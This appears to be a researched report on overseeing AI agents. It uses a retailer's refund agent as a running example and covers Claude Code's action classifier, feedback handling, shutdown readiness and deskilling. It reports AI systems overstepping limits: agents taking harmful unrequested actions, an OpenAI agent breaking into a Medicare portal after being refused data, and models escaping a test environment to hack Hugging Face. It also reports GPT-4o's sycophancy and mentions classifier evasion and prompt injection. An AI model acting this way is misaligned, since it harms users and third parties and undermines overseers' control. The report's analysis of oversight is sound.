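When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses until the user manually approves an action. When the agent runs unattended, there is usually nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. It now refuses the action and lets the agent continue, which is less disruptive, but a person may not hear about repeated blocks until the work is over.

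The classifier described in March works in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. Only if it objects does the model reason about the action at greater length. Anthropic tested this design on 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for its own staff, and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Harmful actions missed |
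|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The experiment in which 1,053 testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands suggests that few people review so carefully.

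The second stage greatly reduces the number of false alarms that people have to review. Suppose, optimistically, that the retailer had a checker that performed equally well on refunds, where errors are less obvious. Of the day's 100 wrong decisions and 9,900 right ones, the quick filter alone would flag about 93 wrong and 842 right, which would take 47 hours to review. With both stages, the checker would flag 83 wrong decisions and 40 right ones, which would take about six hours. The reviewers would correct far more errors than they could find by sampling. But six hours is all the time they had left for the sample, so to keep the sample as well, the retailer would have to raise its £200 threshold or hire someone.

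Anthropic has also compared the two modes in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, all from users who had agreed to share their data. Anthropic counted sessions in which the agent had done something seriously harmful that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. These made up 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode.

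The gap is large and in the expected direction, but auto mode may not have caused it. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because they were working on more dangerous systems. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions under auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if the agent did as much damage. Outside firms have also tried to get harmful actions past auto mode, and Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked most of them and improved as a result.

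### Whether experienced users oversee agents better, or just less

Some users had stopped approving each action before auto mode existed. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for new users.

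Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. Beginners who approve every step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, experienced users have moved from in the loop to on the loop, and may be using their attention better.

The same figures may also mean that experienced users do little overseeing. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even these users leave more than 90% of work steps uninterrupted. Many interruptions have little to do with oversight. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone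 else, they supply context or corrections in only about 3% of work steps.

Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting they had never liked. The most experienced users are also those who chose to keep using the product, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

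Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Since fewer interventions coincided with better work, a rise in interruptions among customers isn't in itself a sign of better oversight. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. As Anthropic says, watching every step of a long task is impractical, but an unnoticed mistake in a complex task can be hard to trace.

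On this evidence, experienced users clearly check fewer individual actions, but nobody has shown that they catch more of the harmful ones. To find out, Anthropic would have to measure what share of harmful actions users stop before they take effect, and whether that share rises with experience. The study does support its advice that governments shouldn't require approval of every action, since many users would switch such approval off or click through it. Anthropic, which stands to benefit from that advice, also cautions that people in other fields may not be able to test an agent's work before releasing it, as programmers can. For example, a refund clerk can't test a refusal before sending it to the customer.

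### Who checks the checker

The main objection to automated review is that the checker is another AI system, which somebody has to oversee and which may fail on the same cases as the agent. In Claude Code, one Claude model normally checks another. Suppose half of the retailer's 100 daily errors come from false delivery scans. If a checker misses 17% of errors regardless of their cause, 17 remain. If it accepts every false scan and misses 17% of the other errors, nearly 60 remain, and managers may trust the result more than they would have trusted one system's, because two systems agreed.

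Part of the answer is to give the checker different information. Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic withheld these so that the agent's arguments or text on a hostile web page couldn't lead the classifier to allow something dangerous. The classifier did worse on the tests when it had the extra material. But withholding material doesn't help when the checker lacks a fact it needs. To catch a false delivery scan, the retailer's checker needs another source, such as the van's route or the customer's photograph. A model from a different supplier would be little help if it had only the scan.

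Independent evidence gives the objection some weight. Researchers at Microsoft found "significant validity gaps" in evaluations where one AI system judges another's output, and concluded that common approaches can give unreliable results about safety. Their finding concerns tests rather than checks that block actions in real time, but it is directly relevant to Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. If the model that graded the harm tends to underrate the harm of the same actions that the classifier allows, auto mode will look safer than it is.

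Overseeing a checker is still a smaller job than overseeing 10,000 decisions. The checker is one program, its performance doesn't decline over a long session, and the retailer can rerun it on old cases after any change. Reviewers can sample the decisions it lets through, but sampling becomes less informative as the checker improves. With only 17 errors left among nearly 9,900 decisions, a team that spent its whole day sampling would find one about every two days. The retailer would also have to test the checker on known errors and count how many it catches. Limits that don't depend on AI, such as the cap on payments, will still work if the agent and the checker make the same mistake.

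Somebody must also decide how strict the checker should be. Anthropic accepted more missed harms for far fewer false alarms, which is defensible for a tool that people would otherwise run with no checks. At the retailer, false alarms take up the company's time, while a missed refusal costs the customer money. An engineer asked only to reduce the reviewers' workload will make the checker more lenient, and customers will lose money without knowing that anyone made a choice. The manager responsible for refunds should set that balance himself and record his reasons.

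## Responding to feedback: from a complaint to a changed system

A customer can immediately notice a fault that the retailer's limits, samples and automated checks all miss. A reviewer who opens the courier's record sees that the parcel was marked as delivered, but the customer knows that it never came. The retailer can learn this from her only if she has a way to complain and somebody acts on her complaint.

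Responsiveness to feedback is the degree to which complaints, corrections and incident reports lead an organisation to change a system when the feedback is right and make amends to the people the system has harmed. An organisation can be good at collecting feedback but bad at responding to it, as the Australian government was when it continued Robodebt despite repeated tribunal decisions against it.

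### One complaint, from receipt to remedy

Suppose that one Monday the courier gives its drivers new scanners that record a parcel as delivered when a driver loads it onto the van. Some of those parcels then go missing. Because of these scans, the agent wrongly refuses 100 customers each day, on top of its usual errors. One customer, who paid £40 for a kettle that never came, writes to complain.

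Her complaint has to reach somebody other than the agent, which would read the same scan and refuse her again. The retailer should log the complaint with the decision, the records the agent used, and the versions of the agent and the refund policy in force that day. Otherwise nobody may be able to reconstruct the decision a week later, if the courier has corrected the scan or the software firm has updated the agent.

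Someone then has to sort the complaint. If one wronged customer in ten complains, the fault produces ten complaints a day, perhaps among 200 from customers whom the agent rightly refused. Reading all 210 at three minutes each takes ten and a half hours, and the four reviewers have no spare time. The sorter has to judge how urgently the customer needs help and whether the same thing could be happening to others. If she files the complaint only under "lost parcel", it will be hard to spot among hundreds of similar ones. Also recording the evidence used to refuse the customer would make ten complaints in a day about the new scanners stand out.

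An investigator compares the scan with the van's route and finds that the courier recorded the delivery before the van had left the depot. She knows that this refusal was wrong, but not how many others were, so she searches for every refusal since Monday that relied on a scan made at a depot. The search also helps her locate the fault. If she blamed the agent, the software firm might spend weeks retraining a system that had reasoned correctly from a false record.

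The manager responsible for refunds decides what to do, because a clerk can't change the policy. Within the hour, he can stop the agent from refusing refunds based on a delivery scan alone, and have the retailer pay small claims of this kind. The retailer will pay some customers whose parcels did arrive, but it can accept that cost for a few days. If he decides to change nothing, he should record his reasons so the next investigator doesn't have to start again.

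Whoever controls the faulty part is responsible for the permanent repair. In this case that is the courier, but in others it will be the software firm, so the retailer's contracts need to set how fast each supplier must act. Microsoft now requires its own teams, when they use another firm's AI product, to write an incident response plan and, where appropriate, report incidents and user feedback to the developer.

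The retailer can check the repair by rerunning past cases on a test copy of the agent. The agent should now pay the customers it wrongly refused and still refuse those it rightly refused. Both checks are needed because an agent that paid everyone would pass the first. A fall in complaints is weaker evidence because customers may have given up complaining.

Finally, the retailer owes money to the kettle's buyer and to everyone else the search found, including the nine in ten who never complained. It should pay them without making them apply, because otherwise it would keep the money of customers who trusted its first answer. It should also explain what went wrong and ask whether the refusal caused any further loss, such as an overdraft fee.

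### What each day of delay costs

The number of people a fault harms equals the number it harms each day multiplied by the days it lasts. For the faulty scanners, with half an hour's work to correct each case individually, the figures are:

| Days until the fault stops | Customers wronged | Customers who complain | Hours to correct every case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| 7 | 700 | 70 | 350 |
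| 30 | 3,000 | 300 | 1,500 |

After two days, the four reviewers could correct every case in just over four days if they did nothing else. After thirty days, they would need more than sixty. At £40 per case, the retailer would by then owe £120,000, including £108,000 to people who had not complained. A single batch payment to everyone the search identified would take far less work, but only if the records show who they are.

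The number of affected customers grows from the day the fault begins, which may be well before the first complaint. If customers typically complain four days after a refusal, the agent will have wrongly refused about 400 people by the time the first complaint arrives. If the team then takes two days to stop the fault, it will have about 600 customers to repay. Companies that measure their response time from the day they open a complaint leave out those first four days.

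A hasty repair can introduce a new fault. The manager avoids most of this risk by separating the temporary rule from the permanent repair. The rule is simple and easy to undo, so he can impose it before anyone fully understands the problem. That gives the courier time to test new software for the scanners.

### What each source of feedback misses

The retailer can also hear about faults from people other than its customers. Each source has its own blind spots:

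| Source | What it finds well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Widespread dissatisfaction, quickly | Whether the answer was correct, and the views of people who don't rate |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors the customer can see, often with facts the company lacks | People who give up, write poorly or don't know about the error |
| Reviewers' corrections | Errors visible in the records | Errors caused by false records, and cases nobody reviewed |
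| Incident reports by staff | Sudden, serious failures | Small, repeated harms, and failures that staff are afraid to report |
| Outside researchers | Weaknesses that insiders haven't thought of | Parts of the system they can't reach, and ordinary unfair decisions |

Adding up reports from several sources won't necessarily correct for these gaps. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 50 customers a week in each of two districts. Ten of them complain in the first district, but only one does in the second, where more people struggle with written English. A manager who ranks problems by number of complaints will investigate the first district, although the harm is equal in both.

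Complaints also reveal only some of the agent's mistakes. Customers may complain when it wrongly refuses to pay them, but they have no reason to when it pays them by mistake. If the software firm adjusted the agent only to reduce complaints, the agent would end up paying everyone.

A complaints channel can't help people who don't know they were wronged. A job applicant seldom knows that software ranked her low because it misread a date. If the retailer's agent is still applying an old returns period, a customer who reads "outside the returns period" will probably believe it.

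People may not know that an organisation has a record of them. Otago Daily Times' *Manage My Health breach* covers a New Zealand inquiry into a patient portal that hackers broke into in December 2025, a case that did not involve AI. The Privacy Commissioner found that large numbers of patients had no idea they had an account and "were therefore taken entirely by surprise" to learn that the breach affected them. A separate flaw had saved some hospital information to accounts that patients had never activated, and those patients could hardly have reported the flaw. An organisation can find such people only by searching its own records, and it then has to contact them. It could, for instance, compare outcomes between groups or rerun old decisions after it discovers a fault.

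### The GPT-4o update: how more feedback made a system worse

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, one of its ChatGPT models, partly in response to users' ratings, and had to withdraw the change within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

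OpenAI trains such a model partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also made changes intended to improve the model's use of memory and more recent data.

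An extra signal can do damage by reducing the influence of a good measure, even if that measure itself doesn't change. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If only quality counts, the candid answer wins by 8 to 5. If both measures count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. In its early assessment, OpenAI similarly believed that the changes had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI published no test that separated their effects, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been proven to be the sole cause.

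Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI chose these results over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

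The trial with users was a poor safeguard against this fault because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just used the same kind of rating to train the model. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well when approval is the test. OpenAI also admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Someone who asks whether to quit her job can rate the answer at once, but she may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

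OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for about four or five days. Like the manager with the scanners, OpenAI took a quick partial measure first and then made a fuller correction.

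Afterwards OpenAI said that it would treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the numbers look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, to consider an early trial for volunteers who want to give direct feedback, and to announce even small updates together with their known limitations. Readers cannot tell from its post whether OpenAI would keep these promises when a popular update was waiting. OpenAI also did not mention any remedy there for people who had acted on the model's bad advice. These people would have been much harder to identify and compensate than a retailer's customers.

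OpenAI had a written principle against sycophancy but had not tested for it before release. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who pointed out that the company's specification for its models had a whole section against sycophancy.

User ratings are more useful as a reason to investigate than as a target to maximise, even if OpenAI's only mistake was to give them too much weight. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Training on user feedback probably helped cause the fault, which came to light partly because staff read user feedback after the launch. The retailer should likewise have someone investigate a cluster of low ratings rather than train its agent to avoid them.

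### What Microsoft's 11,000 submissions can and cannot show

Larger companies receive so many reports that sorting them is a substantial job. In 2025, Microsoft received over 11,000 submissions to its Security Response Center, the team that investigates reported problems. It escalated more than 600 of them, roughly one in eighteen, to full AI safety or security cases. Malicious use and command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run their own commands, were among the most frequent subjects. Microsoft classified 28% of reported cases as "not a vulnerability", 21.3% as information disclosure and 13% as harm derived from AI. Its staff could not reproduce the problem in another 4.5%.

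The figures show that people send reports and that Microsoft's staff sort them. Microsoft also says it used the cases to adjust its safeguards, especially in its Copilot products. But a count of submissions can't show how many faults there are. If the number doubled next year, the products might have become worse, or more researchers might have started looking. Many people who write to a security team are security researchers, and someone who got bad advice about her tenancy from a chatbot probably wouldn't think to contact that team.

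The low share of escalations is also ambiguous, since it could reflect careful sorting or too many dismissals. Microsoft could find out by having different staff re-examine a random sample of the reports it did not escalate. If four in a sample of 200 had deserved a full investigation, that would suggest about 200 missed cases among the remaining 10,400. For the reports it did escalate, outsiders would need to know how long each fault lasted, how many people it affected, and whether anyone told those people.

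A falling count can be just as hard to interpret. Microsoft reports that an AI agent on its websites has reduced the number of customer chats that need human support, and that customers can reach a person when they need one. The fall may mean that the agent answers well, but a company would see the same fall if customers gave up before they reached a human.

### The Medicare portal: telling the affected party

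An organisation that discovers a fault in its own system may be the only one that knows who was affected. OpenAI was in this position in 2026, after one of its agents broke into an Australian government website.

In June, OpenAI had an internal agent research medical spending in Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, the agent found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI discovered the intrusion while reviewing billions of test and training runs. It had started the review after its agents attacked the software platform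 Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

| Date in 2026 (eastern Australia) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff first see the email | 84 |
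| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the breach to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, presumably because of the time difference. By either set of dates, OpenAI waited about a month to report the intrusion after finding it.

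OpenAI sent its email to a public address for tips about security weaknesses. The company explained that a model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password, had read parts of internal files, and had created a small test file. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI's own agent had exploited the weakness, so an address suited to tips from outsiders was a less reasonable choice. Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to see the message. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, from a news aggregator, reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the email. If so, the company had a much more direct way to raise the matter.

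OpenAI conceded that its models "took actions we did not intend". According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. At a parliamentary inquiry in October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the company's apology. He said OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not, Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. He also supported a legal duty to report such incidents.

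OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. That would still have left time to establish the facts, which a company might want to do before alarming a government, especially when it has billions of runs to search. Services Australia did not start to secure the portal until it had read OpenAI's email, so for at least four weeks OpenAI had a record of a weakness that the agency did not know about and that a criminal could have used. The government called the impact relatively minor, and on the known facts it was, but OpenAI could not have been sure that nobody else would find the same way in.

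The government was also slow. Its systems failed to detect the breach, and nine days passed between OpenAI's email and the news reaching the Prime Minister's office. The government commissioned a rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it plans a dedicated regulator that could impose significant penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's third recommendation, which is only to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. The government plans legislation for 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents,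 according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

The government published the recommendations but withheld the review's findings, so outsiders can't judge whether the 18 measures address what went wrong. Companies that report promptly should get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics. That seems sensible, because a company that expects the same fine either way has less reason to report an intrusion nobody else has noticed.

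### Rights to contest a decision and duties to report

European law gives people some ways to make an organisation respond. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

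This right would more clearly help someone refused a loan by software than the kettle's buyer, since a refusal of £40 may not be significant enough to qualify. People also need to know they can use it. If the clerk who intervenes has only nine seconds and the same false scan, the customer will get little more than a second refusal.

The EU AI Act adds several duties for systems that it classes as high-risk:

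- Under Article 86, people can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and the main elements of the decision.
- Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their use. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the systems too, and to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make certain decisions about them.
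- Under Article 73, developers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is ten days after a death and two days for certain very serious or widespread incidents.

All of these duties are probably delayed, because the main high-risk requirements have been postponed to December 2027 and August 2028. Articles 72, 73 and 86 are in a different part of the Act, but they apply only to systems that count as high-risk. Separately, Article 55 has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay since August 2025.

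The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A break-in like the one in Australia, where the agent read some internal files and apparently harmed nobody, might not meet that definition. The faulty scanners almost certainly would not, although they could cost 3,000 customers £40 each.

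Even when the duty to report applies, the report goes to an authority rather than to the people harmed. None of these provisions expressly requires a company that finds a fault to search its past decisions and repay everyone affected. Consumer law may entitle the retailer's customers to their money, but the 2,700 who never complained would first have to learn that the refusal was wrong. In practice, most will get their money back only if the retailer looks for them.

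## Keeping the ability to stop an AI system and take the work back

The retailer's manager could deal with the faulty scanners by suspending one kind of refusal, because an investigator had told him which refusals were wrong. If the investigator had found wrong refusals of every kind and no common cause, the manager would have had to stop the whole agent, even though 10,000 customers a day would still have wanted an answer.

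### Means, people and authority

To stop an AI system, an organisation needs the technical means, people who can do the work in the meantime, and someone with the authority to stop it even when that costs the business money.

The technical means include suspending the agent, withdrawing its access and rolling the system back. Suspending the agent keeps it from taking on new cases. Withdrawing access cancels its permission to use the payment system and customer records, so it can't act even if it keeps running. Rolling back returns the system to an earlier version after a change has gone wrong, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. None of these reverses what the agent has already done. If the retailer suspends the agent halfway through a case, the agent may have sent a payment without recording it, and a clerk who picks up the case could pay the customer twice. So the retailer also needs a list of unfinished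 cases.

These means become harder to use as other parts of the business come to depend on the agent. In the trial, anyone could switch it off without affecting anything else. A year later, the warehouse may send out replacements when the agent approves them, and the accounts department may take its daily totals from the agent's records. Rollback also gets harder with time. A version from the spring may still apply the 30-day returns period, so restoring it to fix a new fault would bring back an old one. If the software firm runs the agent on its own computers, the retailer may not be able to restore an earlier version at all. But the retailer can always withdraw the agent's access to its payment system, so this is the most dependable means for a deployer.

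The shortage of people is easier to measure. If an employee needs five minutes to decide a refund from scratch, the effect of a full stop is:

| | Trial: 100 requests a day | Full volume: 10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Hours a day to decide every request by hand | 8.3 | 833 |
| Employees needed, at six hours each | 2 | 139 |
| Share the four reviewers could decide | all | 2.9% |
| Requests waiting after a three-day stop | none | about 29,100 |

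Before it bought the agent, the retailer would have needed those 139 employees. Suppose it kept four as reviewers and the rest have left. Customers who once waited a week for a refund now also expect an answer within a minute. When none comes, they call, which takes up the time of staff who could be deciding refunds.

The retailer can prepare a cruder way of working for such days. A simple program without AI could pay every request up to £200, while the reviewers decided the 300 larger ones from scratch. Those decisions would take 25 hours of reviewers' time a day, one more than they have. If the agent normally refuses a tenth of the smaller requests, at an average of £40, the retailer would pay out about £39,000 a day more than usual. This would probably exceed its daily limit on total refunds, so someone would need to be able to raise the limit at short notice. The arrangement also couldn't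 last long, because dishonest customers would notice that smaller requests were always paid.

Somebody must then be allowed to spend the £39,000. In the trial, a supervisor could stop the agent on a hunch because her colleagues had time to decide all the requests themselves. At full volume, stopping it costs as much as a year's salary. Her superiors will see that bill the next day, but they may never see what the agent's errors cost customers. The faulty scanners cost customers about £4,000 a day, so a full stop would have been out of proportion and the manager was right to choose a narrower one. But a supervisor who has just noticed something odd doesn't know how large the fault is. If she needs a director's consent, the agent will keep running while she gathers evidence to persuade him. The retailer could avoid this by letting her stop the agent for a day on her own judgement and requiring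 a director's decision only for a longer stop.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Even if a company keeps enough staff, those staff may no longer be able to do the work well. Bainbridge (1983) described this problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about industrial control rooms, with some examples from aircraft. She used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expect. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its human operators unreliable, but they then leave the operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including taking over when the automatic system fails.

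An operator who takes over from an automated system needs control skills, which fade without use. "Ironies of Automation" cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshot and made it swing around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

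The operator must also understand the plant well enough to work out a response that nobody has taught him. People remember what they know more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would remember much from a classroom without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have. The retailer could later face the same problem. Its four reviewers used to decide refunds themselves, but their successors may only ever have checked the agent's decisions.

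Finally, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time. Similarly, on the first morning that an AI system is stopped, a refund clerk may not know that one courier changed its scanners on Monday or that a warehouse has been sending out the wrong kettles.

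This led Bainbridge to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators. Operators get plenty of practice with a system that fails every day but almost none with one that fails once in three years, and a manager will find it hard to justify paying for training that seems unnecessary.

Her paper is an argument based on earlier research, and how well it applies depends on the job. Deciding refunds is very different from steadying a chemical process. Refund rules are written down where a clerk can look them up, and a former clerk would probably be competent again within days, so the retailer should worry more about having enough staff than about lost skill. Lost skill could matter much more in work that depends on trained perception or quick judgement.

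### Colonoscopy in Poland with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy is work of that kind. A doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking among other things for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who had become used to this software performed without it.

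Four Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. This let the researchers compare examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

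| Examinations | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the earlier rate had held, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients. The rate fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

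If the software caused the fall, a clinic that had to switch it off would do worse than if it had never bought it. But the study is observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could have affected the comparison. Busier doctors may have hurried, for example, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which would have helped to test this.

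The examinations with the software on don't resolve the question either. Their detection rate was also below the original 28.4%, though this could be chance. Perhaps the doctors had got worse and the software only partly made up for it. But a change in patients or workload could also have lowered the rate, whether the software was on or off. The centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which may partly be because unusually high figures tend to drop back towards the average. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so it is unclear whether the doctors missed more of the most dangerous growths.

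Three months is also a short time in which to lose decades of skill. The researchers suspect that doctors who come to rely on such a tool become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That would be partly a change in effort, so warning doctors on days without the software might help more than retraining them. Budzyń and colleagues want randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors work with and without AI in random order. One of them, Yuichi Mori, said in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

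### Practising without the system

A company that uses AI can't wait for those trials before deciding whether its staff should practise. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or using simulators where that was impossible. A very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she advised teaching general strategies rather than set responses. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control, perhaps to get practice.

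The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* extends the idea to office work. In its example, a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the feel for what a draft has left out. Pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and the article proposes that employers require other professionals to practise without AI too, instead of leaving it up to them. It also asserts that many of today's overseers could not do the job unaided. It gives no figures for this claim, and the colonoscopy study doesn't support it, because the doctors there still found adenomas in more than a fifth of patients without AI.

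At the retailer, each reviewer could practice by deciding 12 requests a day from scratch, which would take only an hour. If these came from the random sample and the reviewer couldn't see the agent's answer, the exercise would also reduce automation bias, because she couldn't just agree with the agent. The team would spend four of the six hours available for sampling on this practice. In the other two hours it could check 40 cases in the usual way, so the sample would shrink from 120 cases to 88.

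Even with practice, the retailer would still be 135 people short. It could train employees in other departments to help for a few days, but even with 30 of them, staff could decide only about 2,450 requests a day by hand. The retailer therefore needs the cruder fallback as well, and should test it before an emergency. If it stopped the agent for an hour on a quiet afternoon, about 400 customers would get their answers another way. The managers would find out whether the payment system really rejects the agent's instructions, whether anyone can raise the refund limit, and whether the supervisor believes she is allowed to press the button.

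Some systems don't justify this much preparation. If a stop is simple and harmless, Bainbridge advises shutting the system down automatically and repairing it. For example, a shop can suspend its product recommendations for a week without hiring anyone to write them. Other systems can fail within seconds, too fast for a person to take over, so the response has to be automatic and reliable. Bainbridge concluded that people shouldn't build a process if its failure would be unacceptable and they can't build such a response.

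### The training pauses of 2026

It is hard to learn from a drill whether people with the authority to stop an AI system will use it, because little is at stake in a drill. In 2026, two leading AI developers stopped commercially important work.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, which Fortune (2026) reported but did not name. On 7 August, OpenAI slowed work on its forthcoming model Astra because of the model's potential for cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said Astra had played no part in the July breach and told the White House it planned to delay the release.

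On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was also moving resources into safety.

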